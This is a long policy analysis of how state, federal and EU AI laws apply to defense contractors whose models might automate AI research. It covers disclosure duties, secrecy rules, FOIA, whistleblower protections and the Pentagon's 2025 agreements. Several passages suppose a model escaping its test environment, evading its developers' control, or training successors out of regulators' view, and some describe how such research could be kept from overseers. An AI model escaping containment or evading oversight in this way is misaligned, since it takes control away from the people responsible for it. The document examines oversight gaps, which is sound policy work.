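Section 4 contains the bill's only special rule for secret customers. A developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security or national security reasons may postpone the public transparency report until it deploys the model without those obligations, so the public might never see the report. The developer must still send it to an under secretary of commerce, a civilian official, no later than the secret deployment. The sponsors evidently expected developers to have secret government customers and decided to cover those deployments.

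The postponement applies only to this report. A large developer would still have to send the under secretary a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. It would also need a current disclosure statement on file before developing any frontier model, and would have to hire an outside auditor every year. If it redacted a published document for national security, it would have to give the under secretary the full version, whereas California only requires the company to keep the unredacted version for five years.

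The duty to report incidents is also broader. It would cover any unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. If a Pentagon-funded research model escaped its test environment, the contractor would have 72 hours to report it. The exclusion for federal activity would not change this, because loss of control is enough by itself to trigger the duty.

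#### Emergency orders under section 8

Federal law now provides no power to halt research, but Section 8 would create one. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. Anyone who willfully violated an order could face up to ten years in prison.

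A developer could not escape an order by moving the research into a defense contract. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of it and joined in the restricted work. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. A company therefore could not continue the research by fine-tuning a military version or having the restricted model train a successor model for the Pentagon.

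An order to stop the work might not bind the agency that hired the company. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied its longstanding presumption that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. The order would therefore probably stop the contractor but not the agency, which could continue the work with any copy of the model it already had.

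The secretary could also spare military work, because the bill permits orders but does not require them, and an order could apply only to particular people or purposes. The secretary needs nobody else's agreement under the bill, but the president can dismiss the secretary, and a president who wanted the research could make sure that no order stopped it. The requirement that the danger be imminent could also prevent an order, because a program that automated one research task after another might never reach a point at which an official could document a present or impending catastrophe.

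Congress would receive notice of each order within three days, but the notices would go to the commerce and judiciary committees rather than the committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

The bill would make section 8 the exclusive means by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a developer's work because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Read literally, this could restrict the Pentagon as a customer. A contracting officer who stopped a research project because it threatened a catastrophe would be limiting development on those grounds. A court would probably treat a customer's decision to end its own project differently from a regulator's order, but the bill does not make that distinction.

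#### The end of the state laws

Section 9 would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets. Section 9 has no special rule for federal contractors.

If Congress passed the bill, federal duties would replace California's, and they would have no equivalent to California's exception for federal contracts. A contractor would then find it harder to refuse disclosure than it does today. But the disclosures would go to an official in the same administration as the contractor's customer, the Pentagon, and that official probably wouldn't challenge the Pentagon.

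### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill would restrict far more research, so an exemption from it would matter much more. Sanders and Casar propose that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and they used the same words when they announced the bill on September 3 in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Neither document mentions the Pentagon, intelligence agencies or contractors, or describes an exemption for national security.

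As its sponsors describe it, the ban would apply to a contractor, because a company is clearly an entity even when it works for the military. It is less clear whether the ban would apply to a government laboratory. Courts presume that the word "person" excludes the government, but "entity" is broader and could include an agency. However, the penalties, which are prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for organizations, fit private defendants better. A definition that explicitly included or excluded federal agencies would settle the question.

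The ban on "precursor" traits that Reason describes also covers funding and possession, so if agencies count as entities, the Pentagon could neither pay for a system with those traits nor keep one. Even if agencies don't count, the contractor would still break the law by building it.

The bill's temporary pause would apply to more systems than its permanent ban. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would start immediately and cover work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. After the pause, a company would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI.

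Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. The developer of a classified military system might argue that it did not need final approval because the system would never reach the public. It would still have to submit a plan and get a charter.

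The sponsors would also punish anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause and the bans. Under that language, a company that moved research into a defense contract to continue it during the pause would clearly risk punishment. Its best defense would be that the military had independently asked for the work.

Any version of the bill that advanced would face pressure for a military exemption. The day before Sanders and Casar released the bill, President Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call. He would therefore be unlikely to sign a ban that applied to the armed forces' suppliers.

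### The European exclusion

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 contains the kind of exemption that the American texts lack. Under Article 2(3), the act does not apply to AI systems that a company or government markets, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This applies whatever type of organization is doing the work, so it covers a private contractor's work as well as a ministry's. California's exclusion for lawful federal activity does not mention private organizations.

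The act's military exemption covers only uses that are "exclusively" military. Recital 24, an explanatory passage in the act, addresses systems with both military and civilian uses. If a company markets one system for both, it must comply with the act. If a system starts out as military and someone later uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily, that user must make sure it complies. If the military adopts a civilian system, the military use stays outside the act, but the company's duties for the civilian product remain.

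If a developer builds a model under a defense contract and then uses it in a commercial assistant sold in Europe, the military exclusion would not cover the assistant. A system that the developer built and supplied only for an army would stay outside the act.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, but a separate chapter of the act regulates general-purpose AI models, which companies build into many different systems. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether the exclusion covers a model that a developer supplies only to armed forces. If the developer also puts the model on the civilian market in Europe, the ordinary duties clearly apply.

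A defense contract would add little protection from the EU AI Act for automated research, because Article 2(8) already exempts research, testing and development on systems and models before a company puts them on the market or into service. A developer using an unreleased model to build its successor could often rely on that exemption without a military customer. Once the company offers the model in Europe, the duties for the most capable models can still require it to examine risks from development. The EU therefore mainly regulates what reaches its market, while the American laws on internal use cover more of the work inside a company.

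### How far a state can regulate a federal contractor

Intergovernmental immunity limits American states but not Congress, and contractors do not share all of the federal government's immunity. In *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania apply its minimum milk prices to a dairy that sold to the Army. The Army paid more for milk as a result, but the state was enforcing a general rule for milk dealers rather than regulating the Army.

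*Boeing v. Raphael* (2014), often reported as *Boeing v. Movassaghi*, shows when state regulation of a federal contractor goes too far. The Department of Energy was responsible for cleaning up radioactive contamination at a former rocket and nuclear research site near Los Angeles, and had hired Boeing to help. California passed a law for that site alone, with stricter cleanup standards than it applied elsewhere. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held the law invalid because it regulated how a contractor did a job for the federal government and treated that job more harshly than others.

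In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), an eleven-judge panel of the same court considered California's ban on private detention centers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied on private companies to run its centers in the state. California argued that it was regulating the companies, not ICE. The majority concluded that the ban was probably unconstitutional as applied to ICE's contractors because it would override the agency's decision to use private companies and force it to change how it held people in California.

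The Ninth Circuit took a more favorable view of state regulation in *GEO Group v. Inslee* (2025). Washington had passed a law on living conditions and inspections at private detention centers, including an immigration center that GEO ran in Tacoma. A trial judge had blocked parts of the law after comparing the center with state prisons, which did not have to meet the same standards. The appeals court set aside the injunction and sent the case back, reasoning that the center should be compared with other places that hold people in civil custody. Washington's law set standards for how the operator treated detainees but did not close the center or stop ICE from hiring GEO.

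#### Disclosure laws and state bans

These cases suggest that a disclosure law like SB 53 can usually bind a defense contractor. SB 53 covers developers based on their computing power and revenue, whether or not they have military customers. It does not control whom the Pentagon hires or what research it buys. A quarterly filing adds some cost, much as Pennsylvania's price rule did.

The state would have a weaker case if a filing required the contractor to reveal something the federal government had ordered it to keep secret, because California would then be interfering with a federal decision about secrecy. Section 5(d) avoids much of the litigation over such conflicts by deferring to the federal government in advance.

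New York's filing requirement is more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a construction company that had started work on an Air Force base without a state contractor's license. Federal officials had already judged the company fit for the job, and Arkansas could not review that judgment. New York requires a filing and a payment but no proof of competence, so the RAISE Act is easier to defend than the Arkansas license requirement. The defense would weaken if state officials used the filing requirement to stop a company from performing a Pentagon contract.

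A state ban on automated AI research would be even more vulnerable. California could avoid the charge of discrimination by applying the ban equally to every developer. But if the Pentagon had hired a company specifically to have models train their successors, the ban would forbid the service the government was buying. A court following *Newsom* would probably refuse to enforce the ban against that contract, though it could remain valid for the company's commercial research.

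A state ban would therefore not cover military work that a federal agency had ordered, even if the legislature wrote no exemption. A company that merely had the Pentagon as a customer would have a weak claim to immunity for research it chose and paid for itself, because no federal decision would be at stake. This protection is narrower than a statutory exemption for any company with a defense contract.

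The Ninth Circuit's three rulings concern physical sites and do not bind courts in New York or Illinois. No court has applied them to the training of AI models. A judge might struggle to separate federal research from commercial research when one company uses the same model, staff and data center for both. The contract's statement of work would then be important evidence.

### What Congress could require

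Congress can impose rules on contractors that a state cannot. The closest precedent for a federal safety law is *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), a case about text messages. The Navy hired an advertising company, Campbell-Ewald, for a recruiting campaign, and the company's subcontractor texted people who had not consented. The Supreme Court held that the company could not claim the Navy's immunity from the federal law on unwanted messages. A contractor can sometimes avoid liability when it does what the government lawfully told it to do, but the plaintiff said that Campbell-Ewald had violated both the statute and the Navy's instructions.

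A developer accused of breaking a federal limit on automated research would have a somewhat better defense if the Pentagon had specifically ordered the research. But an agency cannot authorize what Congress has forbidden. Unless the statute let the Pentagon make exceptions, the contract should not protect the developer.

Congress could also bind the agencies themselves, which no state could do. The law would have to name them clearly, because courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government. Congress could also forbid the Pentagon to spend money on the research, or let states regulate contractors more strictly, though it would have to give states that permission explicitly. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that gave special workers' compensation rights to federal contract workers at the Hanford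 nuclear site. Congress had allowed states to apply their general compensation laws on federal property, but the Court found no clear permission to treat federal contractors worse than other employers.

Another option is to write the rule into the contracts. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would do this. It defines a contract to include any "other agreement" for developing or training AI for the Pentagon, which should cover other transaction agreements. New agreements would need a clause on reporting security incidents and worrying model behavior, and the Pentagon would have to add the clause to existing agreements within 90 days of enactment.

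Worrying behavior would include "automated research and development toward increasingly powerful artificial systems." Contractors would have seven days to report it to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The department would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Gillibrand's clause would not limit any other duty to report, so a contractor would still have to comply with SB 53.

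The U.S. Senate bill would require a company to report a model's behavior only if the company had not already disclosed it to the Pentagon. A developer whose model unexpectedly began to automate research would have to report it. But if the Pentagon had hired the company to automate research, officials would already know about that ability, and the company could argue that it had nothing to report. The bill would help those officials discover research that a contractor had hidden from them, but it might never alert Congress to research the officials had requested.

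## What defense contractors can withhold from the public and from regulators

A federal contract overrides SB 53 only where the two conflict, so a contractor's duties to California depend on what its contract and federal law forbid it to reveal. Classification rules, a Pentagon clause on unclassified work, and secrecy orders on patents all forbid a company to release information, and any of them could conflict with a state's demand for a report. Other rules, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, only let the government withhold records it holds. These exemptions can keep journalists and voters from learning about the work, but they give a company no grounds for refusing a regulator.

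### Classification and industrial security

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, officials may classify information only if its disclosure could damage national security and it concerns one of eight subjects. One is scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which could easily include ways of training military AI models. Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, nor may they classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

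Information can be classified only if the government owns or controls it, or if someone produced it for the government. A training method that a developer invents with its own money therefore does not become classified just because the developer has a classified contract. The same method could be classified if the developer worked it out for the Pentagon under that contract. A company that wanted its research classified would have to make it part of the contracted work, which might prevent the company from using the results in its commercial products.

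When a contract involves access to classified information, a standard clause requires the company to follow the rules of the National Industrial Security Program, the government's system for protecting classified material in private hands. Main contractors pass the clause on to their suppliers. General Dynamics Land Systems (2026), which makes tanks, includes it in its terms for any order involving such access. Under the program's operating manual, a company with a classified contract also needs government approval before it discloses even unclassified facts about the contract to the public.

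Cleared employees who need the information can still see the work, as can the agency's program and contracting staff. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects most contractors' secure facilities, but it checks how well they protect secrets, not whether their research is safe. Some state emergency and police officials hold federal clearances, but they would still need the federal agency to agree that they need to know the information.

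### The clause on unclassified information

The Pentagon can also control what a contractor says about unclassified work. Its Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds department rules to the general procurement rulebook. One standard DFARS clause, *Disclosure of Information* (2016), forbids a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the contract or a related program to "anyone outside the Contractor's organization". Subcontractors must accept a similar term and send their requests to release information through the main contractor.

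The contractor may release information that is already public or that the contracting officer has approved in writing. It may also release the results of fundamental research (roughly, work that scientists would normally publish) if the officer has determined in writing that the research is fundamental. Research to build a military model would rarely qualify.

A state regulator is outside the contractor's organization, and the clause has no exception for reports that other laws require. When the Department of Defense revised the clause in 2013, someone raised the similar problem that a court might compel a contractor to hand over information during a lawsuit. The department responded by keeping the exception for releases that the contracting officer approves. A contractor with a legal duty to report is therefore supposed to ask the contracting officer for approval.

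Getting approval could take too long for an urgent report. The contractor must ask at least 10 business days, or about two weeks, before the release. An officer could approve a request sooner, but a company that waited for a slow answer could miss both California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and New York's 72-hour deadline.

Only some agreements should include the disclosure clause. According to the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation*, part of a 2026 rewrite of the DFARS, contracting officers use it when the company will handle or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive for the public. In *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that a DFARS clause applies to commercial products and services only if the instructions for using it mention them. The disclosure clause's instructions do not, so an ordinary purchase of a commercial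 chatbot should not include it. Custom research on a successor model is less likely to count as a commercial service. Other transaction agreements are generally outside the DFARS, and the parties decide what the company may disclose.

### Freedom of Information Act requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It does not apply to a company's own files, so a requester cannot use it to get training-run records that only the developer holds.

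Congress gave agencies nine exemptions for the records they do hold. Exemption 1 covers classified information, and exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. A Department of Defense (2017) list of these statutes includes ones on wiretaps, tax returns and export licenses.

Two other statutes could protect AI research in particular. Section 130 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, as published by GovInfo, lets the defense secretary withhold technical data with a military or space application if exporting it lawfully requires approval. Section 4021(i) protects what companies submit when they seek an other transaction agreement, including proposals and confidential technical information. FOIA cannot compel disclosure of these submissions for five years after the Pentagon receives them. A developer's proposal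 for automated AI research submitted today could stay out of public view until late 2031, when the models involved would probably be long out of date. The section does not protect the signed agreement, but the other exemptions may.

#### The Intercept's lawsuit

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave few details of the work when it announced the four 2025 awards (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept sued for the contracts under FOIA, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. By September 2026 the lawsuit had produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They included the original agreements and later amendments, but OpenAI's was the only contract for use on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

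The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality to justify redacting the later deliverables. It also blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026. These passages are among the most likely to show whether a contract included restricted research and who was supervising it.

The government also had trouble identifying the contract in force. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document with a disputed clause on how often OpenAI's models may refuse requests. The outlet had asked only for final, signed contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was one. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised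 to provide the correct one, but gave no date for doing so. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the clause is not in the final contract.

The lawsuit revealed how the deals work and many of the tasks they cover, so FOIA is of some use against this kind of secrecy. But more than a year after the companies signed, the public still had no reliable copy of one of the most important contracts. Someone using FOIA to find out whether a developer was training successor models for the Pentagon might see little more than the heading of the relevant task.

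### Public contract databases

A 2006 law requires data on all unclassified federal awards to be public. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 4.6* (2026) requires contracting officers to enter most purchases in the Federal Procurement Data System, usually within three business days of the award. But officers leave out a contract if the required data would be classified or if another authority excludes it, for example because reporting it would compromise national security. They can also replace the contractor's name with a generic code if identifying the company could endanger the mission, the contractor or the people receiving the goods or services. The officer must record the reason in the contract file, which the public does not see. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a proposed rule from June, would rewrite the part of the regulation containing these provisions,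 so the details may change.

The Department of Defense's *PGI 204.6*, a guide for its contracting staff, limits generic codes to rare cases. It also withholds the Pentagon's contract reports from the public for 90 days after signing. If a developer responded to Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days by signing a Pentagon contract on the first day and continuing the research, the public might not see the contract report until the wait was over.

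This reporting requirement does not cover other transaction agreements, because the regulation excludes them from its definition of a contract action. Many still appear in the procurement database, but Poulson notes in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that they do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's more user-friendly site.

The Pentagon cannot always track a project from one agreement to the next. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department committed more than $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 but did not know to what extent these had led to production awards (GAO, 2025). Outsiders would have even more trouble finding out whether a small AI prototype had grown into a training program.

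#### The Project Maven records

Officials can also remove records that have been public for years. Poulson found that the government had deleted the records of two AI surveillance contracts, worth roughly $200 million in total, with ECS Federal, a technology staffing company. One was a $142 million contract for drone and satellite surveillance under Project Maven. The other, worth $52.25 million, was for gathering open-source and commercially available data on an Army network. Poulson had reported on both contracts three years earlier.

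Ten days after Poulson asked for comment, a defense official cited two paragraphs of the procurement regulation. One lists the types of contracts that officers should not report, including those whose publication would compromise national security or reveal classified information. The other concerns agencies exempt from the regulation, such as the CIA. The official would not say which exempt agency was involved or whether the national security exceptions applied.

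The paragraph on exempt agencies is a weak justification for deleting records, because it provides only that other rules may require those agencies to report some of their contracts. The list of exceptions is a better justification, but it covers what officers should not enter and includes no procedure for withdrawing a record that is already public. Nobody has shown that officials deleted the records to evade a civilian rule, and the research group Tech Inquiry had kept copies. Still, a developer may have a contract even if a search of the database finds none.

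### Patents and securities filings

A patent normally makes an invention public. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defense agency concludes that publication would harm national security. The order can cover an invention that a company developed entirely with its own money. It lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Anyone who willfully violates the order faces up to two years in prison.

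A secrecy order would do little to hide automated AI research. The government can impose one only on an invention in a patent application, and a developer can keep a training method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. The order would cover only the invention, not the training run, the resulting model's abilities or an accident. SB 53 does not require developers to describe their training methods, so an order would seldom conflict with the law.

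Securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares, such as Google's parent, Alphabet, to keep accurate accounts and report important facts to investors, but a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, Rule 0-6, keeps classified information out of their filings. Section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also lets the head of a national security agency, acting under presidential authority, excuse a company from keeping accurate books for its work with the agency. The agency head must issue a specific written directive, which expires after a year unless renewed, and must send the House and Senate intelligence committees an annual summary.

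Neither provision allows a company to defraud investors. A developer would rarely need them to hide research, because securities law does not generally require a company to say how it trains its models, and a $200 million agreement is very small compared with Alphabet's revenue. A contract that used much of a smaller company's computing power would be harder to keep from investors, because the spending and income would affect its accounts.

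### What cleared employees may report

An employee who thinks a classified project is dangerous cannot lawfully give the classified details to a newspaper. Section 4701 of title 10 protects employees of defense contractors who report a violation of law related to the contract, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers reports to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the Pentagon staff who oversee the contract, or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. The law does not expand their right to disclose classified information, so the recipient must be authorized to receive it. It is less clear how the law applies to staff working under an other transaction agreement, which is neither an ordinary contract nor a grant.

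If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. According to Wiley's guide to the DFARS, the employee can sue if the head of the agency misses the deadline for a decision and there is no evidence that the employee caused the delay in bad faith. A contractor also may not make its staff sign internal agreements that stop them from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to authorized federal investigators, but the government's own secrecy agreements remain in force.

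Section 4701 does not cover work for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. A separate law covers employees of those agencies' contractors and permits disclosures to fewer recipients, mainly supervisors, senior intelligence officials, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. An employee can ask an inspector general to pass an "urgent concern" to those committees, but the term excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A complaint that nobody should automate AI research might fail for that reason. An employee who reported that the company had ignored the contract's containment rules would have a better claim.

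SB 53 protects a narrower group, the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text in AGORA, they may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. A cleared employee who reported the concern to the Pentagon's inspector general could therefore obey federal secrecy law and keep the state's protection against retaliation. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, which would need to be secure if used for classified details.

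The employee could still tell the attorney general unclassified facts, for instance that the company had missed a quarterly filing. If the employee then sued for retaliation, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers less when the danger comes from the government's own plans, because its whistleblower sections also exclude lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. The act restrains only the developer, so if the Pentagon suspended an employee's clearance, the company could take that person off the project and say it had no choice. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance to punish a protected report, but courts are reluctant to review clearance decisions.

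### A worked example under SB 53

Suppose the Pentagon hires a large California developer to use its current commercial model to design and train a successor. The developer itself signs the contract and does the training in an approved facility. The commercial model is unclassified, but the Pentagon has classified the successor's existence, abilities and training methods. Training the successor will take more than 10^26 operations, the act's threshold.

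#### The safety framework

The company must still publish its framework, which covers its frontier models in general and need not name the successor. It could redact a passage on classified projects if national security required that, but it would then have to describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allowed.

Keeping the framework accurate could be harder. The company might have promised that outside experts will examine every frontier model before extensive internal use, but be unable to find experts with the right clearances. If it goes ahead without them, it breaks its framework and risks a penalty, unless the contract strictly conflicts with the promise. It also must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. It could add an exception for government work to the framework, but readers of the published change might guess that such work existed.

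#### The release report

No report is due until the Pentagon receives the successor for actual use. The company would then normally publish the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It would also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

Redactions could remove most of these details, but even a fully redacted report would reveal that a new model existed. The company could therefore probably withhold the whole report, relying on either the act's exception for contracts or section 5(e), under which the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the company later released a version to civilian customers, it would have to report on that version.

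#### The internal-use summary

The developer's use of its unclassified commercial model to do the research is internal use. If its staff have assessed whether that model could evade their control while running experiments, the company must send California a summary. It would have to withhold any assessment based on the successor's classified test results, again relying on the exception for contracts or on federal secrecy law.

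The act does not require the company to tell the state when it leaves something out. California's Office of Emergency Services could receive an accurate summary about the commercial model every three months without learning that the model was building a successor. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public would not see them.

#### The incident report

Suppose the successor escapes its test environment and disrupts a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer would have 15 days to report this loss of control to California. If more people were in imminent danger, it would have 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority. That authority could be the FBI, which has staff with security clearances, so the urgent notice need not conflict with the contract.

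The state's form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The company could probably describe the damage to the hospital without classified details, but admitting that its own unannounced model caused the damage might reveal the secret. It would have to ask the Pentagon to clear a limited version of the report, and would still have to submit whatever the Pentagon cleared.

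California could avoid some of these disputes by accepting federal reports instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident rules as a substitute for the state's if they are at least equivalent, even if they don't require a report to California. The federal rules must be meant to address catastrophic risk, so a Pentagon rule on network intrusions probably would not qualify.

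### Oversight inside the government

Defenders of classified research can fairly object that projects kept from the public are still supervised. In the example, the Pentagon would know about the successor and could require more safety testing than California does. It would also hear about some incidents sooner. If intruders compromised a contractor's unclassified system holding controlled defense information, the contractor would have 72 hours to report it to the Pentagon.

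The Pentagon's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can both audit classified programs. Other transaction agreements for prototypes worth more than $5 million must generally give GAO access to the company's records. The Pentagon must also notify the congressional defense committees at least 30 days before starting a special access program, which limits information more tightly than ordinary classification. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can restrict some of the information to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

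Congress and inspectors general have powers that the public and state regulators lack. A congressional committee can question officials in a closed hearing, and Congress can cut off a program's money. An inspector general can examine contract files and interview staff.

But overseers who have access may not use it. An ordinary classified contract to automate AI research would not automatically require the notice that a special access program does. The defense secretary can block an inspector general's audit to protect national security, although Congress must receive an explanation. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, so an inspector general who challenged a program the president wanted would risk dismissal.

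Supervision of AI work is also less developed than supervision of weapons. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, notes that the Pentagon stations staff from its Defense Contract Management Agency inside weapons plants, while AI developers oversee their own safety. The public cannot judge the government's testing standards either. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

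Overseers with security clearances could detect violations of a federal limit on automated research more easily than California could. They would have less to enforce if Congress had passed no limit or had exempted military work from it. Members of Congress who objected to the research could still try to stop its funding, but they would have to persuade their colleagues without telling voters what the program did.

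## What AI developers' defense agreements since 2024 pay for

In most of the defense work AI developers have made public since 2024, they give military staff access to existing models or adapt those models to military tasks. No published term pays a company to have its models do AI research or train their successors. The closest is a task in OpenAI's contract, which is to refine models meant for national security, but the government has blacked out the task's description in the latest version.

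### The first partnerships

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept. The company then removed those words but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and other weapons, to help defense systems detect and respond to hostile drones. OpenAI would train its models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so even this early deal involved more than access to a finished product.

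In November 2024, Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, whose license had forbidden military use. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, soon offered Defense Llama, a version it had trained further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Anyone can download Llama's weights, and an agency that has a model's weights can modify the model on its own computers and use it in research without telling the developer. Meta's permission allowed the government to do this but included no payment to Meta for research.

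In November 2024, Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to offer its Claude models to military and intelligence users inside Palantir's software, on an Amazon cloud approved for data classified up to secret. Anthropic probably could not use the exception for federal contracts in California's SB 53 where Palantir holds the contract with the agency, because Anthropic is then a supplier to Palantir. Anthropic also built Claude Gov models for national security customers. When it announced them in June 2025, it said they refused less often when handling classified material. A month later, it said agencies across the national security community were using them.

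In February 2025, Google removed the bans on weapons and some kinds of surveillance from its AI principles. The principles dated from 2018, when employees had protested against the company's work on Project Maven.

OpenAI and Google had adopted these restrictions voluntarily, and no authority could stop either company from dropping them. Developers can withdraw their current promises about automated research just as easily, apart from the notice and penalties that state laws attach to published safety frameworks. But OpenAI and Google had to edit public documents, so journalists could see what had changed, whereas a new task in a classified contract would leave no public record.

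### The 2025 prototype agreements

In 2025 the Pentagon began dealing directly with the developers. OpenAI received the first award in June, and on July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of similar size to Anthropic, Google and xAI. All four are other transaction agreements for prototypes. CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering a single question. For example, it might search maintenance records, compare them with a parts inventory and draft an order.

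Albon (2025) notes in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the announcement did not specify which missions the work would support. According to The Washington Times, OpenAI's own examples included improving how military families get health care, examining data on purchasing programs, and cyber defense. The company also said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies (Breaking Defense, 2025).

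#### How much the Pentagon has committed

Each agreement could be worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon initially committed about 1% of that. HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, lists initial commitments of $1,999,998 each to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its entries for Anthropic and Google describe the task in almost the same words. The combined total would approach $800 million only if the Pentagon took up all its options, which Breaking Defense (2025) noted was not guaranteed.

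EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) lists a fourth award, to a San Francisco company, AIQ Phase LLC. It has the same date, ceiling and opening payment as the Google and Anthropic awards, and the next agreement number in the series. This is almost certainly the xAI award, but the listing does not name xAI, so a search for that name could miss it.

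By March 31, 2026, the end date in HigherGov's entry for OpenAI had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the money committed had risen by one dollar. OpenAI had agreed a month earlier to put its models on classified networks, so the payment for that work must have come later or gone through another agreement, or officials must have kept it out of the database. The public figures are therefore a poor guide to the current size of the work.

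The opening payments came from the Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation. That budget also pays for many kinds of prototypes, so its use here does not show that the payments were for research on new models. HigherGov lists the OpenAI award under code DA10, the government's category for business software supplied as a service. Breaking Defense likewise described the four awards as spending on widely available commercial technology, in contrast to custom military research by traditional defense contractors.

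HigherGov also lists the OpenAI award as competed, so the Pentagon may be able to buy a successful prototype without a new competition.

#### What the released contracts require

The contract documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit are more detailed than the announcements. They required the prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", a requirement that could cover almost any military task. All four companies also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon.

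The Pentagon could give a company test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI. Under the contracts, the briefings were meant partly to inform the "development / release of technologies". Suppose officials gave a developer a set of questions on identifying ships in satellite images. The developer could test each new model on the set and adjust the training until the scores improved. The Pentagon would then have influenced the next model without paying for it, even though the developer designed and trained the model for its own reasons.

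In return, the companies would give the briefings and seminars and join the simulated crises described above. They would also comment on the department's AI strategy, and Google would brief officials on how adversaries were using AI.

In other sessions, the companies would forecast the risks of their future models. A company that expected its next model to automate much of its own research might tell officials so months before it had to report anything to a state. But the Pentagon would be paying for a prediction about that research, and nothing in the released text calls for the company to carry out the research to make the forecast.

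Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, doubts that such forecasts are reliable. She told The Intercept that the ones developers have offered so far contain little evidence and emphasize risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race. If she is right, the exercises could influence later decisions about research, since officials who repeatedly heard from developers that a rival was about to pull ahead would find it easier to justify sponsoring faster work. The forecasts from these exercises are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they emphasize such risks.

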